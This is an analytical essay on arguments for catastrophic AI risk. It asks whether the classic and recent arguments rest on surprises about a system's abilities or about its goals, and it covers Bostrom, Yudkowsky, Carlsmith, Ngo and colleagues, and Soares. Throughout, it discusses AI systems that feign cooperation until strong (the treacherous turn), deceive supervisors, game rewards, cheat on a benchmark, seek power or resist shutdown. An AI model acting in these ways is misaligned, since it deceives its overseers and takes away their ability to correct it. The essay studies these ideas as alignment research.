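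Some people argue that seeking power will have very little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent does not want, so this argument assumes something about the agent's desires. That is a good reply about $h$, since becoming more skilful does not make an agent care less about people. It is less convincing about $s$, because greater ability does make failure less likely.

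Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer another way to strengthen the case. They concede that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as countries compete without wiping each other out. But countries also deter one another, and people may be unable to deter an AI that is much more powerful than they are. They add that AI systems might live in hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing them, taking the products of their work and frustrating their goals. Such conditions would lower $u$ in the model. If $u$ falls to 0.3 and $h$ is still 0.2, the system tries to take power once its chance of success exceeds 50%. Its developers would then have to worry about how they treat it as well as what it wants.

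The case that nearly any goal leads to power-seeking is weakest in a world with many powerful people, institutions and AI systems, none of which has a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks convergence might be of relatively little use for predicting how agents would behave there. A jump in one system's ability would be dangerous mainly if it put that system far ahead of all the others.

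### Highly capable systems with small goals

Drexler thinks much of this debate starts from the wrong picture of advanced AI. If any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, as Bostrom holds, then it can also serve small goals. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and making it more intelligent would not change that. For a task with limited scope and duration, gathering resources for the long term wastes effort, so training can discourage it.

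Drexler argues that superintelligent abilities could come from a large collection of such services, some of which would develop new ones. Each would do a limited job and then stop. Together, they would still tend to acquire resources and improve technology, as the world economy does, but Drexler sees no more reason to attribute a will to them than to the economy. He does not claim that every system would be safe. For example, a system with internet access whose objective was to move as much money as possible into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price.

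If Drexler is right that people can build systems like this, a system can be highly capable without seeking power. Whether people will build them is a separate question. Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are very useful for complicated work, so developers may build them deliberately or produce them by accident in training. Developers have since built many agents that pursue long tasks, which is some evidence for Carlsmith's prediction.

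A limited task is also not enough to make a system safe. Russell's robot only has to fetch one cup of coffee, but it still disables the person who might interrupt it. It has no reason to seize large amounts of resources, but it does have a reason to resist shutdown for the next few minutes. Drexler's argument is much stronger against the long-term accumulation of power than against such brief resistance.

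### What follows from a jump in ability

If Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is true, an unexpected jump in ability can be enough for a misalignment argument. Developers who accept it would expect any sufficiently capable agent to seek power, unless they had a specific reason to think theirs was an exception. Their only mistake might be underestimating how capable their agent had become. But the argument would still depend on a premise about dispositions, even though that premise is a general law about what capable agents want and does not require anyone to be surprised by a particular system's goal.

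If only Goal Realization is true, learning that a system is more capable shows that power would be more useful to it or easier to get. If Goal Pursuit is also true, the system will probably seek some power, perhaps only by asking for a larger computing budget. Either way, the argument for catastrophe needs a further premise about how much this system wants power and what it would do to people to get it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that almost any goal could lead to catastrophe through instrumental goals, but accepts that a perfectly specified safety goal should minimize this danger. If so, preventing dangerous instrumental goals depends on specifying the right goal.

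The further premise does not have to be certain to justify concern. Tarsney says that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

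## Where the classic arguments place the surprise

Omohundro and Bostrom worked out instrumental convergence in 2008 and 2012. Earlier writers who warned that machines would surpass their makers needed another reason to expect trouble from the machines' aims, and some gave none. We can identify these writers by assuming that a machine's dispositions remain those its makers foresaw and accepted.

### Lovelace and Turing

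The mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes in 1843 on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Read strictly, this means the machine could never surprise anyone who fully understood its orders.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, answered Lovelace in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." Many of these surprises came from his own hasty mistakes, such as assuming that the voltage at two points in a circuit was the same. But he thought that people who shared Lovelace's view were making a deeper mistake. They assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, even though a programmer can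 write every rule a machine follows and still not know what it will do.

A wrong guess about a voltage tells us little about what a machine can do in general or what it tends to pursue, so this reply to Lovelace doesn't favour either kind of surprise. Turing also said that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. So someone could know a machine's dispositions without knowing how it works.

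A year later he made the much bolder claim that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that "therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. If he meant that the machines would seize control, his argument is missing a step, because he had not explained why they would want to.

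Turing's remarks can also be read more mildly. He went on to refer to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which includes a treatise warning that people will come to depend on machines so heavily that they end up serving them. That could happen even if the machines have no desires and their dispositions never change, so the risk is structural. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a remark that fits this reading, in which Turing says that people would feel "greatly humbled" by cleverer machines even if they could keep them subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

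### Wiener's wrong purposes and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, rejected Lovelace's view outright. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". His best evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. This was almost purely a gain in ability, since nobody doubted that the program was trying to win.

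Wiener argued that because such machines are fast, people might understand what one was doing only after it had finished, and so not know when to turn it off. He compared these people to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. This problem raises the chance that safeguards fail, one of the three probabilities multiplied together earlier, but it has no bearing on the machine's goals.

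Wiener had a separate argument for that. Programmers could not use real nuclear wars to train a machine to fight one, so they would have to use a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt must make certain that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". If the machine had only the dispositions its makers foresaw and accepted, it would still play faster than they could follow, but it would not sacrifice the country for points. The argument about war is therefore about misalignment, and Wiener stated its premise about purpose explicitly.

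He was less careful in a passage on slavery. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote, and suggested that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. If this were generally true, any unexpected gain in intelligence would be a reason to expect disobedience. But a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and the analogy assumes that a machine will too, which is the point at issue.

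Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program of the time, replied in *Science* four months later. In the excerpt printed in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denies that a machine has a will. He argues that its apparent intentions are either its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified.

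Samuel's account is a good answer to the passage on slavery but a poor one to the war game. The machine in the war game needs no will of its own to sacrifice the country, because doing so is a subsidiary intention derived from an instruction to score points. Turing had already explained how a programmer could give that instruction without foreseeing the result. Samuel's account also fits modern training badly. Researchers who rewarded an agent for collecting a coin never specified that it should run to the coin's old location, but it learned to do so.

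Two decades later, in comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 position that the danger of machines lay in "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. Wiener's two positions are closer than Samuel thought, since writing the wrong rules for a war game is a human stupidity that a machine could embody.

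### Good's condition

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. In this "intelligence explosion", he wrote, "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

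Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we* notes that people who quote Good's passage often leave out the condition at the end. That condition makes the outcome depend on the machine's disposition, while the shortened passage describes only its ability and gives no reason to fear it. Good had been more explicit in a 1959 report, where he wrote that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He did not oppose the project, and began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

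Good's condition requires only the first machine to be docile, but the explosion consists of machines that other machines design. Good (1962) had imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up to that of a baby Newton, then educating it and asking it to design its successor. People might know the young Newton's character well but know almost nothing about the successor's. Even a docile machine could get its successor's goals wrong, as a human designer could. An intelligence explosion would therefore both surprise people with new abilities and leave them ignorant of the machines' dispositions. This makes it a poor example of a capability surprise alone, although Good treated abilities and dispositions as separate questions.

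### Yudkowsky's two failures

In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky warns against the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, the leap from what an AI could do to what it will do. He also argues that people will underestimate AI because they think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and possible machines, the two are close together, so an AI improving at a steady rate could seem dull for years and then quickly pass the whole human range.

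That is a capability surprise, but the chapter attributes the danger to two ways of failing to build a friendly AI. One is technical failure, in which "it doesn't work the way you think it does". Yudkowsky illustrates this with a possibly apocryphal story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the researchers' photographs, including ones it had not seen, but all the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and it had learned to recognise clouds. He warns that such failures are especially dangerous because the system appears to work until the context changes. A jump in ability can change the context by giving a system options that nobody could test before.

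A philosophical failure means successfully building the wrong thing. The example is communism, which many honest people once expected to make everyone better off. If they had programmed an AI to bring it about, the AI might have worked perfectly, but it could not have changed course after seeing the results, because its programmers would have made communism its goal rather than making everyone better off.

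Technical failure is by definition a surprise about the system's dispositions, so it cannot occur if its makers foresaw those dispositions. Philosophical failure can still occur, because the makers can be wrong about the goal itself. In the communism example, the AI does what its makers intended and foresaw, so it is not misaligned on the usual definition, but the effect of communism on people surprises them. A capable AI given a bad goal that its makers sincerely believe in is closer to misuse, except that they mean well.

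### Bostrom's combination

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest version of the classic case. It begins with ability. Bostrom expresses the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and $R$, which he calls recalcitrance, is how hard it is to improve. Suppose, as a simple case, that the system does all the work on itself, so that $O = I$, and that it becomes easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that $R = k/I$. Then $dI/dt = I^2/k$. Starting from $I = 1$, with $k$ equal to 12 months, the solution is

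$$I(t) = \frac{12}{12 - t}$$

with $t$ in months. Intelligence doubles in six months, doubles again in three, and again in six weeks. Developers who expected the second doubling to take as long as the first would get a shock. The formula becomes infinite at 12 months, so something has to break down before then, and if improvement gets harder as the easy ideas run out, there may be no explosion at all. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff might last only minutes, hours or days. The project behind it could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world.

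The equation does not cover goals. Bostrom addresses those with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. In the paper that introduced the thesis, he pointed out that an artificial mind need not care at all about things that matter to social animals, such as loyalty or reputation.

People usually cite the orthogonality thesis as a reason for worry, but it rules out both the idea that a very intelligent machine must be kind and the idea that it must be dangerous. If intelligence and goals can vary freely, we learn nothing about a system's goals by discovering that it is more intelligent than expected. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises moving from this claim about what is possible to a stronger one about what is likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument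 warrants.

Bostrom needs the stronger claim, and he gives two other reasons for it. One is instrumental convergence. The other is that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, is much easier to program than human flourishing, so a hurried team might well end up with a simple one.

Bostrom's idea of the treacherous turn explains why developers might not notice that an AI has goals they would reject. While the AI is weak, it has good reason to cooperate, because otherwise they would change it or shut it down. It strikes once it is strong enough to win. Until then, each improvement seems to make the system safer, but Bostrom warns that "when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

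A little probability shows how far this undermines testing. Suppose developers put the chance that their system is only pretending to cooperate at 20%. If a pretender never slips, a thousand clean tests leave that figure at 20%, because both kinds of system pass them all. If a pretender slips in 1% of tests, it gets through a hundred of them with a probability of about 37%, and the developers can lower their estimate to

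$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.37}{0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.8} \approx 8\%$$

Testing a system's dispositions works to the extent that the system is bad at pretending, so an unexpected gain in ability also weakens the evidence developers already had about them. A treacherous turn still requires a hidden goal. A system whose goals its developers foresaw and accept has no reason to hide them and wait for a chance to act, however strong it becomes.

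### Competence and malice

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the classic case its most popular short form in a 2015 Reddit Q&A: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." By itself, this means that ability is the danger. But his next sentence described a superintelligent AI as extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and added that "if those goals aren't aligned with ours, we're in trouble". People who repeat the slogan without that condition turn an argument about misalignment into the inference from ability to danger that Yudkowsky had warned against.

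The slogan also invites a confusion about malice, since a system's goals can be wrong in many ways without being malicious. Hawking compared humanity to an anthill on land that an engineer is about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme. The engineer doesn't hate ants, but indifference to them is also a disposition, and a more considerate engineer with the same skill might have moved the anthill.

| Argument | If dispositions stay as foreseen and accepted | Treatment of the two surprises |
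|---|---|---|
| Turing in 1951 | Human dependence on machines remains a danger | Ambiguous |
| Wiener on the war game | The machine no longer sacrifices the country | Separates them |
| Wiener on slavery | Nothing is left to cause the disobedience | Conflates them |
| Good with his condition | The first machine is docile, though its successors may not be | Separates them |
| Good without his condition | Ability remains, with no stated danger | Ambiguous |
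| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Technical failure disappears, and philosophical failure remains | Separates them |
| Bostrom's full case | No hidden goal, so no treacherous turn | Separates them |
| Hawking's slogan without its second sentence | Competence remains, with no reason for harm | Conflates them |

Most of the confusion is in the quotable versions of the arguments. The longer texts nearly always include a premise about goals, so the more serious criticisms concern whether that premise is compatible with the premise about ability.

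### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the classic case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion drawn from them is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

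They object that "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to think about what is worth doing. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. An argument is invalid if its key word changes meaning, so they test this one using each meaning throughout.

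If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone raised to value only paperclips, for example, could come to see that this was absurd. An intellect that exceeds ours in virtually every domain should also be able to revise its goals in this way.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control is doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, it would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system that could consider these facts couldn't also consider that some things matter more than winning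 at Go.

Müller and Cannon also consider two ways to repair the classic argument. The first is to claim that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. Defenders of the argument would then have to state and justify that claim. The second is to claim that a system could see what is right and not be moved to do it, which Müller and Cannon regard as possible but in need of much more argument. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could still do significant damage "if designed or used badly". That is mostly a warning about misuse and accident, although bad design could also include a faulty objective.

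The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, but it would need a standard for judging them, and the only standard it has is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to protecting ecosystems will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will usually be the one it already has. Häggström describes an exception, in which a stronger AI promises the maximiser $10^{17}$ paperclips if it changes its goal and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser agrees because changing its goal will lead to more paperclips.

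On the thoughts that the Go player seems unable to have, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. It can also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". That claim is false if the term means losing more games of Go, but true if it means breaking more of the Ten Commandments. In the second case, the machine can know that the claim is true without caring.

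This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, provided that moral knowledge doesn't compel action. Häggström admits that it might. He gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the combined hypothesis that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them makes it act on them. He also admits that his own reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes from the start that an AI can have a stable final goal. But he doubts the Tall Order and notes that uncertainty about it only reduces the risk. If $t$ is the probability that it is true and $r$ is the risk of catastrophe if it is false, the total is at least

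$$(1 - t)\,r$$

If $t$ is 0.3, an invented value, and $r$ is 10%, the risk is still 7%. The risk could be higher, since the moral truth might not favour humanity. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a perfectly moral machine might convert our brains into something that produces more of it.

GPT-5's cheating on *ImpossibleBench* is a little evidence for Häggström's view, since it suggests that a system can understand a rule without being motivated to follow it. But GPT-5 is far from the kind of mind that either paper is about.

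The dispute matters for capability surprises because it concerns whether they are evidence about a system's goals. Under strict orthogonality, they are not. If the Tall Order is true, a system that turns out to be smarter than expected is probably also *better* than expected, so on Müller and Cannon's objection a capability surprise would be reassuring. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that growing intelligence moves a system's goals towards one of several stable end points, some good and some terrible. In that case a jump in ability would change the system's dispositions, and developers could no longer rely on the ones they had accepted.

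### Ability and goals as one project

In 2020, Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, took questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* about his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in which he had examined the classic arguments. He objected to the idea that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate engineering projects, the first of which might finish long before the second. He argued that the two are intertwined in practice, though he did not dispute that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

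His examples include a thermostat, the chess computer Deep Blue and systems trained by reinforcement learning. A thermostat can be said to have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, but the sensor and switch that give it this goal also give it all its ability, so nobody could build a capable thermostat first and choose its goal afterwards. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, fits the classic picture a little better. It searched millions of positions a second and scored them, and a programmer could have reversed the scores to make it try to lose. But the scoring also contained much of its knowledge of chess, and its skill was no use for any goal outside the game.

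In reinforcement learning, the reward shapes a system's abilities and goals together. The same adjustments that make a robot good at walking also make it tend to walk, so engineers don't add that tendency after the robot has learned to move in general. This gives developers some protection against badly chosen objectives. If they reward a cleaning robot only for removing dust, and it smashes vases to reach the dust behind them, they will conclude that it doesn't work, not that it is a superb cleaner with a bad goal. They will have to improve its objective before they can sell it.

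One reply is that a system can learn skills and goals together and still learn the wrong goal. The agent that ran to the coin's old position acquired its skill and its unwanted goal in the same training, and nobody could tell that goal from the intended one while the coin stayed in place. Learning the two together therefore protects only against faults that show up while people are watching.

Language models are also closer to the classic picture than a thermostat is. Companies first train them to predict huge quantities of text, which gives them broad abilities, and do much of the shaping of their behaviour later. The two stages are not fully separate, because models also pick up human values from the text. But a company can now find that its model has a skill the company never deliberately rewarded, which is hard to imagine with Deep Blue.

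Garfinkel also questioned how suddenly AI would advance. In the classic case, AI is usually still fairly modest when one project suddenly produces a system far ahead of everything else. He thought gradual progress more plausible, which would mean that developers met weaker versions of a problem first. For example, before any system could deceive everyone, others would try to deceive people and do it badly. The calculation above counts these systems as pretenders that slip. They would give people a warning and something to study.

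So far, the evidence on speed mostly supports him. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, which is far from a takeoff lasting days. Gradual progress does not refute the classic case, because its premises about goals do not depend on a sudden jump. But it does change the role of surprise. If warnings come early, a catastrophe requires people to miss them, misread them or carry on despite them. The case then also relies on a claim about how developers behave, which is not far-fetched given that OpenAI missed warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in.

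## Where recent arguments place the surprise

Developers of a language model choose the data, the rewards and the training method, and an algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well. They do not program a goal into it directly, as Bostrom imagined a hurried team doing and choosing the wrong one. Since about 2021, people arguing that AI could cause a catastrophe have therefore had to explain what goals training is likely to produce, and many of them expect developers to misjudge those goals.

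### Goals that fit the training but not the intention

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022, revised 2025), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann give one of the fullest versions of this argument. They assume that a model is trained in the usual two stages, first on prediction and then by reinforcement learning, with people's approval as the reward. A model that behaves well in training can still fail in new situations, either by becoming incompetent (capability misgeneralisation) or, like the coin-collecting agent, by competently pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation).

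Their own example is a simple game in which an agent earns rewards for opening boxes and needs one key for each box. During training, there were always more boxes than keys. Every key was useful, so an agent trying to collect keys would have earned as much as one trying to open boxes. The researchers then tested the agent with more keys than boxes. With ten keys and three boxes, for example, an agent trying to open boxes would stop collecting keys after the third. The trained agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

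The agent's ability to collect keys was no surprise, since it had been doing so all along. Unlike the boat race, this experiment rewarded what the researchers wanted, which was opening boxes. They were wrong only about what the agent would pursue once collecting more keys no longer meant opening more boxes. If its goal had been to open boxes, as they intended, it would not have failed in this way, however good it was at finding keys.

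Ngo and colleagues explain why the difference matters by describing an agent that plans. In simplified form, it chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \hat r\big(\hat p(s,a)\big)$$

$\hat p(s,a)$ is the agent's prediction of the outcome of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat r$ is its learned estimate of how rewarding that outcome is. Better predictions make the agent more capable and usually reduce its mistakes. But if $\hat r$ is too high for keys, better predictions only help the agent get more keys. So an improvement that would fix capability misgeneralisation can make goal misgeneralisation worse.

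Their rule of thumb is that training favours goals that consistently go together with reward. A wrong goal can be favoured if people keep rewarding the wrong thing. For example, supervisors with false beliefs will reward a model for being convincing more than for being truthful. A model might also learn to pursue the reward mechanism itself, such as the score its supervisor records. Or a goal might go together with reward only by coincidence, because of the tasks used in training. Many tasks require resources, so training might repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the model pursues them for their own sake.

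Ngo and colleagues argue that a very capable model may understand what its developers intended without adopting it as a goal, because the training algorithm, not the model, selects the model's goals. The algorithm favours low error and simplicity, and a bad goal can offer both, just as a good one can.

They do not estimate how often this will happen, and they accept that a model might learn good goals alongside bad ones. But they doubt that the good goals would reliably stop the model from acting on the bad ones. Suppose a model wants to make money and also wants to be honest, but its idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. The more money-making strategies it can think of, the more likely it is to find one that meets its standard of honesty but not ours. Greater ability increases the danger here only because the model's idea of honesty was already wrong.

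Surprise has a smaller part in the argument that Bales and colleagues set out. They ask why AI systems would seek power, how they would get it, why the result would be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. Ability matters mainly to the second question. A system might be much more capable than people, there might be a huge number of copies, or people might simply hand power over. Surprise matters to the question of deployment, where it helps answer the objection that developers design these systems and would lose money in a catastrophe, so they will take care to prevent one. Bales and colleagues reply that if misaligned behaviour proves hard to foresee before deployment, "as some suspect it will", careful developers and regulators may lack the means to prevent it. In this argument, the danger comes from the systems' goals, and surprise explains why precautions might fail.

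### Grown rather than crafted

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that modern AI is grown rather than crafted. Engineers choose the procedure for training a language model, but it produces a mass of numbers that nobody selected individually and nobody can fully explain. From this they argue, according to Carlsmith's essay on the book, that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange, inhuman drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that in a much more powerful system those drives will lead to catastrophe.

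Because an AI is grown, its developers may understand its abilities as poorly as its drives. But their ignorance is no reason to think that the drives are bad. A dog breeder who has watched many dogs of the same breed can predict, without understanding a dog's brain, that it will be gentle with children. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also need to claim that an AI's drives will be strange, and that its good behaviour so far is a poor guide to what it will do with more power.

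One of their reasons for expecting trouble is almost statistical. In a large mix of complicated preferences, they write, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", which means that the AI can never fully satisfy it. The AI could then always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. If it has $n$ independent drives and each has a probability $p$ of being open-ended, the chance of at least one is

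$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a system has 50 drives and each independently has a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 92%. These figures are invented, but they show how a low probability for each drive can still make an open-ended one very likely.

Carlsmith questions whether an AI would have so many different drives, since it might instead fix on a single odd stand-in for reward. He also points out that a drive can give an AI some reason to take over the world without giving it enough reason. In the earlier model of when a system tries to take power, an open-ended drive implies only that $u$, the value of not trying, is less than 1. If $u$ is 0.99 and the AI has no aversion to harming people, it needs a better than 99% chance of success before it will try. If its aversion is 0.05 instead, it will never try. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares generally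 assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, and that this may be false of AI with intermediate abilities.

He is also less sure that AI drives will be strange. Natural selection could not make early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn about honesty and helpfulness from human writing early on, so training can at least draw on those concepts. He concedes that understanding a concept is different from being motivated by it.

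Carlsmith's main reply is that safe motives may not have to be very human. If people planned to let an AI reshape the future without ever correcting it, a small error in its values might be fatal. He would rather have AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which he thinks allows more room for error. The refusal would apply to actions rather than long-term results, so the AI would refuse to lie now even if that led it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith compares the strangeness of such an AI to that of image-recognition software, which can be reliable enough for practical use even though specially altered pictures that would fool no human cause it to make mistakes.

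Carlsmith admits that this reply leaves serious problems. If an AI also pursues long-term results, it may find a harmful way to achieve them that its prohibitions don't cover, and strange motives are harder for people to predict. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI that is smarter than humans.

If Carlsmith is right, even a disposition surprise is not enough to establish the case for catastrophe. Developers could be completely wrong about why an AI behaves as it does, and it might still behave safely in every situation it actually meets. That case also requires showing that the AI's unexpected motives would lead it to seek power in at least one of those situations, and that it would succeed.

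### "We do not understand what we have built"

People often sum up the idea that AI is grown by saying that we do not understand what we have built. This may be true in several senses, which support different conclusions.

| What developers do not know | What follows |
|---|---|
| How the system produces its answers | Nothing definite about its abilities or its goals |
| What the system can do | A risk of misuse and accident |
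| What the system tends to do | A risk of misalignment, as large as the chance that its tendencies are harmful |
| Why the system behaves well in tests | Weaker evidence that it will go on behaving well |

The first kind of ignorance is the easiest to demonstrate, and it is what many people who use the phrase mean. Someone who concludes from it that AI will turn against us has moved to the third row and also assumed that the unknown tendencies are likely to be bad. Both steps need more support than the fact that nobody can read the numbers inside a model. Ngo and colleagues offer some when they explain how training could produce wrong goals.

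Jacob Steinhardt, who worked with Pan on the tests of flawed rewards, made a similar argument in 2023. He had noticed that larger models often gain abilities that smaller ones show little sign of, and he argued that an ability will probably appear sooner or later if it would help a model do better in training. He applied this to deception, which he defined as fooling supervisors instead of doing the task because fooling them earns at least as much reward.

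"Deception" can mean either an ability or a tendency. Larger models became able to do modular arithmetic, but nobody concluded that they would do it unasked. Likewise, if deception is only an ability, having it doesn't imply that a model will use it. Steinhardt's definition also includes a reason to deceive, which is that training rewards it. His argument therefore has a premise about dispositions, which readers miss if they remember only that deception might "emerge" as arithmetic did.

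Training can reward deception even in a very simple system. Ngo and colleagues describe a claw that people meant to reward for grasping a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to grasp the ball, presumably without any understanding that this fooled people. A language model that can work out what its supervisors will believe has many more ways to earn rewards by deceiving them. That ability makes deception possible or more effective, but the model becomes likely to deceive because training rewards it.

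### Planning that nobody asked for

A developer might also be surprised that a system pursues goals at all. Carlsmith discusses this possibility under "Byproducts of sophistication" in his 2021 report. Suppose a company trains a model only to predict text. Good predictions might depend on deciding which information to look at and which lines of reasoning to follow. With enough training, the model might start making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a detailed picture of the real world. Its designers might not expect this or be able to tell whether it had happened.

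Planning might also arise from a combination of systems. In one of Carlsmith's examples, one AI proposes business plans, another predicts how much each would earn, a third judges whether people would find each plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides a plan into tasks. None of them is trying to make the company rich, but together they behave like a system that is. The designers intend that result, but Carlsmith warns that complicated interactions between systems could also produce the same kind of behaviour by accident.

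This can be divided into surprises about capability and surprises about disposition, though it may look like a third kind because it seems to be neither a new ability nor a wrong goal. It is a surprise about capability if a text predictor unexpectedly proves able to draw up a plan, and about disposition if it makes plans in order to bring something about, because pursuing any goal at all is a disposition. Carlsmith adds that a system might infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless to its developers, which would be a surprise about capability.

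Agency is still worth considering separately. A company that thinks it has built a tool has no reason to check whether the tool has goals. If the company is wrong, it will not have tested any of the system's goals, let alone accepted them. Those goals could be harmless. A text predictor that plans only how to predict text better is doing exactly what its developers trained it to do, although it might then seek more computing power. Whether it would take drastic steps to get that power depends on the same questions about instrumental convergence that apply to any other agent.

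Carlsmith's main reason for expecting AI that plans and understands power is that it would be useful for complicated work. He does not rely much on such agency arising by accident, and says it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if these systems turned out not to be especially useful. He is also cautious about saying which tasks require planning, because people have often wrongly predicted that AI would need the abilities humans use. For instance, many would have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the strategy game StarCraft, but it was unclear whether the program that played it was planning.

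If AI systems become agents mainly because agents are useful, most developers will not be surprised to have built one, because they will have meant to. Accidental agency then matters mostly for systems that people have tried to keep from becoming agents, such as a text predictor they trust because they believe it has no goals.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares makes the most direct argument from a leap in ability to misalignment. He expects some team to eventually build an AI whose skills extend far beyond its training, so that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He expects its good behaviour to prove shallow at the same time, and calls this a "sharp left turn".

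He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives described in plain English, let their operators remove them from games, avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After one system makes the leap, its skills keep improving in new fields, but it no longer wants its operators to shut it down, and it deceives them if that helps.

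Soares gives two main reasons why ability would carry over and good behaviour would not. The first is that many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so almost any training pushes a system towards general competence, while nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers want. The second is that competence gives a system instrumental reasons to stay in operation, which work against any training to accept being shut down.

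Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes a similar argument from Yudkowsky that training can correct a false belief, because it leads to wrong predictions, but can't correct a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour in every training exercise. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that this helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps behaviour that fits human values.

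The argument therefore depends on the premise that alignment generalises less well than capability. If they generalised equally well, OpenMind's system would become much more powerful and still let its operators shut it down. The premise is about dispositions, meaning what a system will tend to do in situations it has never met, but it doesn't require separate evidence about a particular system's goals. If the premise is true, developers who discover a large enough leap in ability should also expect to have been wrong about the system's dispositions.

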